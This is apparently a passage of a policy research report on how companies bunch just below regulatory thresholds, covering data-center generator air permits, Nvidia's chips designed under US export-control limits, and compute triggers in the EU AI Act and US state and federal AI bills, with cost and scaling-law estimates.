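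Some companies in the area have avoided major status, but Microsoft applied for a major-source operating permit in its *Abbreviated Application for Title V Operating Permit*, which covers 73 diesel generators on the same road as one of the Vantage campuses.

In Covington, Georgia, ServerFarm is developing a data center with 37 diesel generators. VoltaGrid planned to install 33 gas generators beside it, totaling 90 megawatts, to power the site for about a year until it could connect to the grid. The two companies applied for separate minor permits. Local groups want the state to require one major permit because all 70 generators serve the same facility. Rives doesn't identify the customers, so it's unclear whether the site is for AI.

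The groups say that if VoltaGrid really is a separate energy provider, the Georgia Public Service Commission has to regulate it. VoltaGrid denies that it is a retail electricity supplier under state law. The commission set a hearing for December 9, 2026.

Construction had started without the permits. Maurice Carter, a retired project executive, photographed the site in June after hearing about the work. Aerial pictures later showed that ServerFarm had installed 36 of its 37 diesel generators and that VoltaGrid was installing gas generators. Georgia issued VoltaGrid a stop-work order in July and is investigating both companies. Carter's group had begun looking into the project because of a public notice that the state posted in November 2025. EPA's proposal would make such notices optional.

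Amazon plans 592 backup generators at a $10 billion AI campus in Richmond County, North Carolina. Duke Energy, the local utility, will run another 57 there for less than a year, until the grid connection is ready. The Southern Environmental Law Center argued that Duke's generators belong to the same source as Amazon's because they stand on Amazon's land and serve only Amazon. Duke replied that Amazon has no control over whether Duke complies with its own permit (Rives and Bennett, 2026). The state agreed with Duke and approved two synthetic minor permits on August 28, 2026.

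That decision may give too much weight to who operates the machines. The law center urged the state to ask for the contract between Amazon and Duke, which would show who decides when the generators run. However, both companies agreed to use catalytic controls to qualify for minor status. Amazon says its controls will cut nitrogen oxides by at least 90%, which would lower actual emissions for every hour its generators run.

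### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI relied on the claim that its gas turbines were temporary, rather than on an emissions cap. Its Memphis data center began operating in 2024, partly on gas turbines, before the company had applied for an air permit. According to AP (2025), local officials said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days. The Southern Environmental Law Center replied that no such exemption covers turbines, and that more than 364 days had already passed. The disputed threshold is a length of time, so it doesn't limit how much a plant emits.

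A similar dispute over a second plant, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, also reached court. An xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, runs turbines there to power Colossus 2, which The Center Square's *NAACP sues xAI over air pollution near Memphis data center* describes as the main training site for xAI's Grok models. Of the disputed sites, this one has the clearest connection to AI training.

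The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 over 27 turbines operating without a permit. The number had risen to 57 by mid-May, according to *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*. The NAACP wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines and require the best available pollution controls. Mississippi's regulator had decided that the turbines need no permit, and the US Justice Department cited that decision in June when it asked the judge to dismiss the case. The department also argued that the suit threatens AI innovation and the energy AI needs. The judge does not appear to have ruled.

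In its January turbine rule, EPA wrote that portable turbines may qualify as mobile engines, which supports xAI's general position. But Clark Hill notes that the current definition doesn't mention turbines and that the exclusion needs another rule before it takes effect.

### Why developers stay below the threshold

For many of these projects, delay is probably the biggest drawback of being classified as a major source. VoltaGrid's generators in Covington and Duke's in North Carolina are meant to run for about a year or less. A year-long major-source review would take up the entire period when the developers need them.

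Developers also give up little by staying below the threshold when their generators are for backup. At Herndon, Amazon gave up hundreds of hours of running time that it was unlikely to need. A developer with a gas plant gives up more because the plant runs every day. This may be why the most serious disputes are over gas.

These cases show that companies building for AI plan around legal thresholds when crossing one would delay a project. In several of them, though, a data center developer or power supplier holds the permit, not the AI company. The permits also don't regulate training compute. A limit on generator hours doesn't slow down the computers, whereas an AI company that shortened a training run to avoid a compute trigger might end up with a weaker model.

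Developers also respond to deadlines. They filed 19 applications under Virginia's old standards for data center generators before stricter ones took effect, including one for a Google project. Oil & Gas Watch found that those generators could emit up to 671 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and that the new standards could have cut this by more than half.

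## AI chips designed to fall under export-control limits

In October 2022, the US government began requiring a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading supplier, responded by making versions for the Chinese market that stayed under the limits, and the government has revised its controls several times since. Nvidia said openly that it had aimed for the threshold, whereas in most of the earlier cases researchers had to infer from permit files or a farm census whether anyone had done so.

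### The 2022 limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department office that regulates exports, required a license only for a chip that reached both of these limits:

- processing performance of 4,800, counted as trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation
- a transfer speed of 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips, not counting ordinary working memory

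A chip reaches the first limit if it can do 600 trillion 8-bit operations or 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Transfer speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The bureau planned to refuse most license applications.

Both figures are maximums, like a plant's potential to emit. The bureau takes the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure and assumes every part of the chip works at once. The transfer limit also covers a chip that a user could program to exceed it, so Nvidia couldn't comply by slowing its chips with software limits that a customer could remove.

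A chip needed a license only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid needing one by lowering either property, and it chose transfer speed. The A800 kept the full performance of the A100 (4,992, just over the performance limit), and the H800 kept the full performance of the newer H100 (about 15,800). In November 2022, Nvidia told The Verge that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to an article reposted by technology24foryou (2023).

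Specifications usually list the links between A800 or H800 chips at 400 gigabytes a second. The rule counts every connection to another chip, including the connection to the rest of the computer, which adds 64 gigabytes a second for the A800 and 128 for the H800. The H800's total is therefore 528. Nvidia builds its links in units of 50, so it could have added one more unit to the H800, but a second would have exceeded the limit of 600.

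### The 2023 replacement

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had learned of uncontrolled chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the limit on transfer speed. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that limit. The rule kept the performance limit at 4,800, renamed the measure total processing performance (TPP), and applied the limit regardless of transfer speed. The A800 was 4% over the limit, and the H800's TPP was more than three times the limit.

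The bureau also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could have matched a restricted chip by combining several smaller ones. The bureau said it had designed this limit "to preempt future workarounds". For data center chips, the 2023 rule worked like this:

| TPP | Performance density | What a sale to China required |
|---|---|---|
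| 4,800 or more | any | license |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | license |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | advance notice |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | advance notice |

Under the notice procedure, the exporter waited 25 days while the government decided whether to object. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers needed no notice or license if their total processing performance (TPP) was below 4,800.

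Nvidia (2023) listed the A800, the H800 and a gaming card, the RTX 4090, among the products that would need a license under a rule due to take effect in mid-November. According to Fortune (2023), the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before then. Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reports that the government had already told the company in late October that the limits applied to its data center chips immediately.

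### How close the chips came

Nvidia's H20, a data center chip for China, does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Multiplying by the bit length, eight, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) puts the chip's performance density at 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100.

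| Chip | Measure | Chip's figure | Limit | Margin below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | transfer speed (2022 rule) | 464 | 600 | 23% |
| H800 | transfer speed (2022 rule) | 528 | 600 | 12% |
| H20 | TPP (2023 rule) | 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% |
| H20 | density (2023 rule) | 2.9 | 3.2 | 9% |
| RTX 4090D | TPP (2023 rule) | about 4,708 | 4,800 | 1.9% |
| RTX 5090D | TPP (2023 rule) | about 4,750 | 4,800 | 1.0% |

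The H20 needed neither a license nor advance notice. At 2% faster, it would have needed notice, so Nvidia apparently thought it worth giving up a little speed to avoid even a 25-day review. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) described the new chips as "perfectly straddling the line". They published the chips' specifications on November 9, about three weeks after the government announced the rule, and reported that Nvidia already had samples.

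The last two chips in the table are gaming cards. 3dtested's *Nvidia launches China-specific RTX 4090D Dragon GPU* reports a TPP of 5,286 for the ordinary RTX 4090, which is 10% over the limit. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official* reports that Nvidia left 456 of the card's 512 tensor cores working in the Chinese version and kept the same clock speeds. Tensor cores do most of the arithmetic for AI, so TPP falls in proportion, to about 4,708. The Chinese version also depends on the exemption for chips not meant for data centers. Its density is about 7.7, so Nvidia would need a license to market it for data centers.

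Nvidia cut the advertised AI speed of the later RTX 5090D by 29%, to 2,375 trillion operations a second, according to 3dtested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*. That figure is for 4-bit operations and includes a doubling of speed from skipping zeros. The rule does not count that doubling, so the chip's TPP is about 4,750.

A chipmaker that can switch off cores one group at a time can get much closer to a limit than an industrial plant can. Ozaltun and colleagues estimated that about a third of plants miss the emissions figure they aim for by more than 8%.

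### What the H20 kept

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing performance, but it reads from memory faster, at 4.0 terabytes a second compared with 3.35 for the H100, according to an Nvidia data sheet posted by Cisco. Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 one limited memory speed.

Memory speed matters most when a chip runs a finished model. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), each stored in one byte. To produce each token, a word or piece of a word, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes from memory. That takes 17.5 milliseconds on the H20 and about 21 on the H100, so a single user could get at most 57 tokens a second from the H20 and 48 from the H100.

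A chip can serve several users with each pass through memory, but each extra user adds about 140 billion operations. The time for one token per user is roughly the longer of the two tasks:

time = max(bytes read ÷ memory speed, operations ÷ processing speed)

The H20 needs 0.47 milliseconds per user for the arithmetic, compared with 0.07 for the H100. In this example the H20 is faster for up to about 44 simultaneous users and slower beyond that. With 200 users, the H100 would be about four and a half times as fast. Real chips don't reach these peak speeds, and long conversations need extra reading from memory, which favors the H20. Patel and colleagues put the H20's advantage over the H100 in running language models at more than 20%, close to its 19% advantage in memory speed.

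Training is different because it needs far more arithmetic for each byte the chip reads. A developer would need nearly seven H20s to match the processing performance of one H100. But the H20 has the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice that of the H800. The government had removed the old transfer limit, which let Nvidia restore the link speed it had cut the year before.

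### From published limits to licenses

On April 9, 2025, the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two, which effectively made the H20's own performance the new threshold. The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

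Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and purchase commitments in the same quarter that it sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips (Nvidia, 2025). Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* how the administration then assured the company in July that it could resume sales. Fortune (2025) connects the reversal to a truce in the trade war between the United States and China.

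President Trump went further after meeting President Xi later that year, saying he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chip has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, and a memory speed of 4.8 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia's specifications. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing H200 applications case by case. It approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

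By then the Chinese government had become the main obstacle, because it wanted companies to depend less on American chips. In July, a US official told Congress that very few H200s had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licenses followed in August, but most of each company's US-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. On November 17, Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

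The US government also set a threshold for remote access that month. Chinese companies had been renting chips in other countries' data centers, which the limits on shipments didn't prevent. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H200s. The rule took effect on November 19, so there is no evidence yet of how data centers will respond.

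An operator might try to stay under the new limit by dividing its Chinese business among several sites, but the rule adds together "linked" data centers, those that share resources and workloads over a network. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether the rule would count them together, and whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers. Splitting would hardly affect a customer who only wanted to run many copies of a finished model, but it would be less useful to one training a single large model, which requires the chips to work together.

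### Compliance or circumvention?

On one view, Nvidia did what the government asked. The bureau published exact limits so that exporters would know which chips they could sell without a license, and it said it was trying not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade". In 2023 it chose to leave some data center chips entirely uncontrolled. Nvidia then built a chip that met those limits and lost billions of dollars when the government changed its policy.

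Critics see chips designed to fall just under the limits as a workaround, and Patel and colleagues use the word "circumvent" in their title. A supplier that knows the exact limit can reduce only what the government measures and keep as much as possible of the capability the government wanted to restrict. The bureau found that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training as controlled ones, which supports this view.

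The critics have the better case on the H800, which matched the H100's AI processing performance and had only a lower transfer speed. The H20 is harder to judge. The 2023 rule was mainly about training, and the H20 was a much weaker chip for that purpose. The result was poor only if the government also wanted to restrict China's ability to run models, which neither set of limits measured properly.

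Reviewing each sale avoids this problem, because an official can consider memory speed or anything else that seems important. But it makes the outcome depend on trade negotiations and who is in office. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and reversed course about three months later, though the chip had not changed.

### How far the comparison goes

Nvidia's chips show how precisely a company can stay below a threshold when it controls the measured quantity and knows the limit in advance. They also show that a product can stay under a limit and still improve in ways the regulator doesn't measure. Both points could apply to limits on training compute.

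Nvidia's incentives differed from those of an AI developer, though. Crossing the export-control limits could have cost Nvidia most of its Chinese market for AI chips, while a developer that crosses a compute trigger can usually still sell its model but takes on extra legal duties. Nvidia also had to weaken its chips for only one market and sold full-strength versions everywhere else. A developer that shortened a training run would have a weaker model to offer all of its customers, unless it trained a second one.

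Nvidia had good reason to be open about designing chips to fall under the export limits, because Chinese customers needed to know they could legally buy them. A developer that deliberately kept its training compute below a regulatory threshold would not have that reason to disclose it.

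## Compute triggers in AI law and the reward for staying under them

Export controls apply to chips before anyone has used them, while several AI laws apply to the models that developers train on those chips. The running variable in these laws is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute trigger is the amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The European Union has set its trigger at 10^25 FLOP, and California has set one at 10^26.

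Training compute is a proxy for a model's capability and danger, much as a plant's potential to emit is a proxy for its actual emissions. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate a model's training compute before the model is finished and ready to test. But two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in capability and danger.

### The triggers in December 2026

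The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue in the notification that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the trigger as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new evidence.

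California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties and the fines apply only to developers that also have yearly revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that crosses the compute trigger must still publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

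| Law or bill | Compute trigger | Further test | Main duties above the line | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Commission can designate smaller models | test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents | $1 million per violation |
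| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | revenue over $500 million | publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | 10^26 | revenue and spending, in two tiers | publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year | up to $1 million a day in an earlier draft |

Congress has not passed a compute trigger. The July version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply its main duties to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need an assessment by a federally licensed verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, puts roughly five companies in that top tier.

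The revenue tests also create gaps. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, had a maximum penalty of $1 million a day, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but a company needed a minimum revenue to count as even an ordinary "frontier developer". *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, another forum post, pointed out that Safe Superintelligence, which had over $3 billion in funding and no revenue, could have trained a model above 10^26 without telling anyone. The July bill dropped the revenue minimum for its basic duties, but a company without sales would still escape the audits.

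Under the July text, an official in the Commerce Department could raise the compute trigger but not lower it. The official would have to take account of advances in algorithms, which is odd because those advances let developers build the same model with less compute, and that is a reason to lower the trigger. Raising it would mainly spare smaller companies as large runs become cheaper. A bill from September 2025, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, also used 10^26 and would have let only Congress approve a change.

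Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Two more proposals followed in early December. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three proposals but doesn't give a compute trigger for any of them.

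The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered owners of very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high triggers in later US bills to the order.

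### Stopping at 0.99

A developer can estimate a run's compute from two numbers. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9.9 × 10^24 operations, 99% of the EU trigger. Training it on about 15.15 trillion tokens would reach the trigger. The developer chooses the parameter and token counts in advance and can stop the run at any point, so it has finer control than Nvidia had when it designed a chip to fall 1.3% under an export limit.

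Later training makes this harder, though. California's definition of a frontier model, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, counts compute from the original run together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. (Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers.) If a developer stops the original run at 99% of the trigger and then adds reinforcement learning worth 5%, the total is 104%. A developer that wants to stay below the trigger has to leave room for training it may not have planned yet.

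### What crossing the line costs

Companies don't publish what they spend on these duties, so any estimate of the notch's size depends on assumptions. If the EU duties require fifteen specialists at $400,000 each and another $4 million for outside testing and security, they would cost $10 million a year.

The final training run is easier to price. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. A run of 10^25 operations would then take about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour.

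| Training compute | Cost of the run | $10 million of duties as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million | 71% |
| 10^26 | $140 million | 7% |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | 0.7% |

These figures leave out failed runs, experiments and salaries, so the true shares are smaller. Still, duties that would be a minor expense for a leading developer could be a major one for a company just above the EU line. A 10^25 run also gets cheaper as chips improve, while salaries for safety specialists probably won't fall, so the cost of the duties relative to the run will rise each year.

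The revenue tests in California and New York exempt many of the companies least able to afford compliance. A company with less than $500 million in revenue avoids most of the burden without shrinking its model. A company above that threshold is less likely to weaken its main product to save $10 million. The EU has no revenue test, so bunching seems more likely at its compute trigger than at the American ones.

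A developer that crosses the compute threshold and complies doesn't pay a fine, so fines affect how many developers comply once they are over it. A $1 million fine in California is less than 1% of the cost of a 10^26-operation training run. In the EU, a company with $10 billion in worldwide revenue could owe up to $300 million, which is more than the run would cost.

### A wait can cost more than the paperwork

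For many power projects at data centers, delay was probably the biggest drawback of major status, but none of the compute triggers in force requires a developer to wait for approval. In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission but doesn't have to delay the model's release while officials read the notification.

A licensing law would change this. Suppose review takes 60 days, and improved methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. In that time, rivals' methods improve by a factor of 3^(60/365), or about 1.2. Waiting 60 days to release a model therefore sets a developer back about as much as training it with a sixth less compute. A developer planning a run of up to 1.2 times the trigger would do better to stay below it, even if the paperwork were free. With a 90-day review, the range extends to about 1.3 times the trigger.

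Leading developers may already face this kind of wait. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement in effect formalizes the Trump administration's current approach. If officials decide informally which models to review, a developer can't count on avoiding the wait by keeping its training compute below a published threshold.

### How much worse is the smaller model?

Researchers measure a language model's errors in predicting text as its loss, and a lower loss is better. Some of the loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is reducible loss, which falls smoothly as training compute rises:

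reducible loss = k × C^(−a)

Here C is training compute, k is a constant, and a sets how quickly extra compute reduces loss. If a = 0.05, a developer that wants to use 1.25 × 10^25 operations but stops at 0.99 × 10^25 uses about a fifth less compute. This multiplies its reducible loss by (1.25/0.99)^0.05, an increase of about 1.2%. If a developer cuts a run of 10^26 operations to 0.99 × 10^25 to stay below the EU trigger, its reducible loss is about 12% higher.

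The exponent of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). That paper's formula has no term for unavoidable loss, so the exponent describes total loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) separates unavoidable from reducible loss, and its fit implies an exponent of about 0.15 for the reducible part. This triples the estimated percentage increase in reducible loss from a small cut in compute. Leading developers rarely publish such fits for their newest models, so neither exponent was measured on a 2026 system.

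A delay is easier to interpret than a percentage of loss. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer that stays at 0.99 × 10^25 can match the model it gave up after

12 × ln(1.25/0.99) / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 months

This calculation needs only the ratio of the two runs and the rate of improvement, because the exponent cancels out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the rate is about fourfold a year.

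| Run given up to stay at 0.99 × 10^25 | Rise in reducible loss, a = 0.05 | Rise, a = 0.15 | Delay at threefold a year | Delay at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.5 months | 2 months |
| 10^26 | 12% | 41% | 25 months | 20 months |
| 10^27 | 26% | 100% | 50 months | 40 months |

If AI systems that help with research have raised the rate to tenfold a year, the shortest delay would be about five weeks. But the rate may be lower for developers confined to small runs. Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that much of the past improvement depended on scale, and that small models had gained far less than earlier estimates suggested.

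The delay continues even after the developer matches the model it had originally planned to train, because its rivals have improved by then too. A developer that always trains with a fifth less compute than a rival stays about two and a half months behind. If the developer stays under a fixed trigger while the rival's runs keep growing, the gap widens with every new model.

Loss leaves out much of what matters to customers and regulators. It is an average over all kinds of text, so a 1% change could hide a large change in one skill, such as writing software or planning a laboratory procedure. It also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Customers don't pay in proportion to loss. If most of them want the best model available, a developer whose model has a 1% higher loss than a competitor's could lose far more than 1% of its sales.

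Suppose a developer planning a run of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP would lose a tenth of the model's annual sales by being two and a half months behind. At the assumed costs, stopping at 0.99 × 10^25 would save it about $3.7 million in computing and $10 million in compliance, so it would gain from stopping if the model's annual sales were less than about $137 million. A company selling a specialized model in Europe might well be in that position. A company with $1 billion in annual sales from the model would lose $100 million to save less than $14 million.

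### Will developers size runs to the line?

Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* lists critics' concern that the EU threshold may encourage developers to optimize their models to fall below it. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued more broadly, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to work well. Developers can make a model more capable without a larger training run, for example by using better data or letting it compute for longer when it answers.

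The scaling estimates support these critics in the case of developers who plan to go just over the threshold, because the last fifth of the compute yields only a small improvement.

Leading developers, though, would lose far more by staying under a trigger than they could plausibly save on compliance. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, puts leading models at around 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times the EU trigger, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The table shows a delay of more than three years for a developer that gives up a run of that size to stay under the EU trigger. Even to stay under a 10^26 trigger, a leading developer would have to give up nine tenths of its compute and would fall about two years behind.

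Sacks was objecting to a proposed American trigger of 10^25. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he had found the figure in a draft bill written by Anthropic and warned that it would eventually cover much smaller startups. His argument was about cost, but it is also relevant to avoidance. If the trigger is far below the leading models, their developers won't be tempted to stay under it, but smaller companies could realistically choose to. A trigger near the leading models would cover fewer companies, all of which would have strong reasons to exceed it.

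Leading developers also already have many of these duties because of their other models. Once a company has written a safety framework for California and hired the staff to follow it, keeping its next model at 0.99 × 10^26 saves it little. The EU's duties apply to each model separately, so a large company could still avoid some testing and reporting by keeping a smaller model below 10^25, though it would probably want to do some of that testing anyway before selling the model.

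Voluntary commitments reduce the saving further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Hashim and colleagues report that pressure increased in November and December 2026, when the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A company that has to hire auditors anyway doesn't avoid that cost by staying below a state's trigger. A voluntary promise is weaker protection because the company can withdraw it just when keeping it becomes expensive.

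The EU's power of designation should also discourage bunching, at least among developers of popular models. Under Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a law firm's copy of the text, the Commission can designate a risky model even if nobody has notified the Commission about it. A developer could therefore limit its compute and still face the duties. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal paper on these thresholds, lists other measures a regulator could use, including benchmark scores, revenue and number of users. A developer can limit its training compute fairly easily, but it would be unlikely to turn away customers to avoid a test based on users.

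That leaves a fairly narrow group with a strong reason to stay below the threshold, namely developers that would otherwise train their largest model slightly above 10^25 FLOP, sell it in Europe and earn modest revenue from it. They aren't necessarily careless, and many would be making the same choice as a farmer who builds two barns instead of three to stay under a size limit. How much bunching to expect depends on how many such developers there are, and therefore on where real models fall relative to the threshold.

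### What a compute cap would need

A plant needs a synthetic minor permit because the Clean Air Act applies based on how much the plant could emit, whereas the compute laws apply based on how much compute a developer has used or plans to use. A company with enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations can therefore train a model at 0.99 × 10^25 without permission, and it never has to prove that it stopped there.

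The 2023 executive order counted capacity in one respect, by requiring companies to report any cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would pass the EU trigger in about 28 hours and reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. If a law treated every owner of such a cluster as a frontier developer, an owner who used it for weather forecasts would want an enforceable limit on training, for the same reason that the owner of forty backup generators wants a limit on operating hours.

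Such a limit would have to start with a declared plan that gives the number of parameters and tokens, the chips, and any later training the developer expects to do. The law already requires part of this from developers who intend to cross the trigger. In the EU, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the trigger or of the moment "it becomes known that it will be met". According to the Act's recitals, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing resources in advance. Suppose a developer plans a 100-day run of 2 × 10^25 operations at a steady speed. The model passes the trigger on day 50, but the developer knew before day 1 that it would, so waiting until day 64 to notify the Commission would be too late.

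California's definition of a frontier developer also includes a person who has started a run and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. An investigator could compare a declared plan of 0.95 × 10^26 operations with the developer's chip rentals and investor presentations, much as EPA compares a suspicious permit with loan applications. But a developer that really plans to stop at 0.99 × 10^26 does not have to notify regulators under either law, so they learn nothing about the runs just below the threshold.

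The cap on training compute would be simpler than an annual limit on tons of emissions, because compute accumulates over the life of a model and never resets, so no rolling total is needed. The cap would have to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it should leave a margin, as Minnesota's 90-ton permits do. A cap of 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations would leave room for counting errors and later repairs to the model.

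Metering is harder because chip speed varies. A run on 4,000 H100s for 60 days uses 5.76 million chip-hours. At full 16-bit speed, the chips would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU trigger. At 40% of full speed, they would perform 8.2 × 10^24 and stay below it. A limit on chip-hours alone would have to assume full speed to guarantee that the developer stays below the trigger, so it could allow only about 2.8 million chip-hours. If the developer could switch to 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast, the limit would have to be 1.4 million. A real run would then perform only a fraction of the operations allowed below the trigger, and few developers would accept such a limit.

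A better permit would require developers to calculate training compute in two ways and compare the results. The first calculation would use the formula based on parameters and tokens, with figures from the training logs. The second would multiply chip-hours by the recorded speed, with the chip-hours checked against the cloud provider's bills. An inspector can confirm the number of parameters from the finished model, but nobody can reliably determine the number of tokens from it, so the developer would have to keep logs of the data and save copies of the model during training. If the logs showed 9 × 10^24 operations and the bills suggested twice that, the inspector could ask the developer how the remaining chip-hours were used.

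A developer would also need a reason to volunteer. In the EU, it might accept metering in return for an assurance that the Commission wouldn't designate the model while the cap held. The Commission might refuse, since it would be giving up the power to designate a small but dangerous model.

Some lawmakers want to impose limits on the largest developers instead. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal office set bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models", according to Hashim and colleagues, and compute is the most obvious input. California Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill on December 7, 2026, that would cap the compute large developers use to build more capable systems. The bill would also require these developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports of how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according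 to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

That bill would supply the metering and records that the present triggers lack, but it would also give companies a reason to dispute how their compute is classified. Companies often run one model to generate training data for the next, and a company near its cap could benefit from recording that work as ordinary use. The cap would also need regular revision. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer limited to the same amount of compute could, after two years, build a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start.

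## Whether AI models trained so far cluster below the triggers

Apparently no developer or official has said publicly, in a company filing or elsewhere, that anyone sized a training run to stay under a compute trigger. Public estimates of training compute don't show a cluster just below the triggers either, but they are so few and rough that a real cluster could go unnoticed.

### Models near the two triggers

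The most complete public count comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates how much compute developers used to train their models. Its list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP covers the period up to about mid-2025 and has 33 entries, 25 of which include a compute figure.

| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 | 9 | Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus |
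| 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 | 10 | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B |
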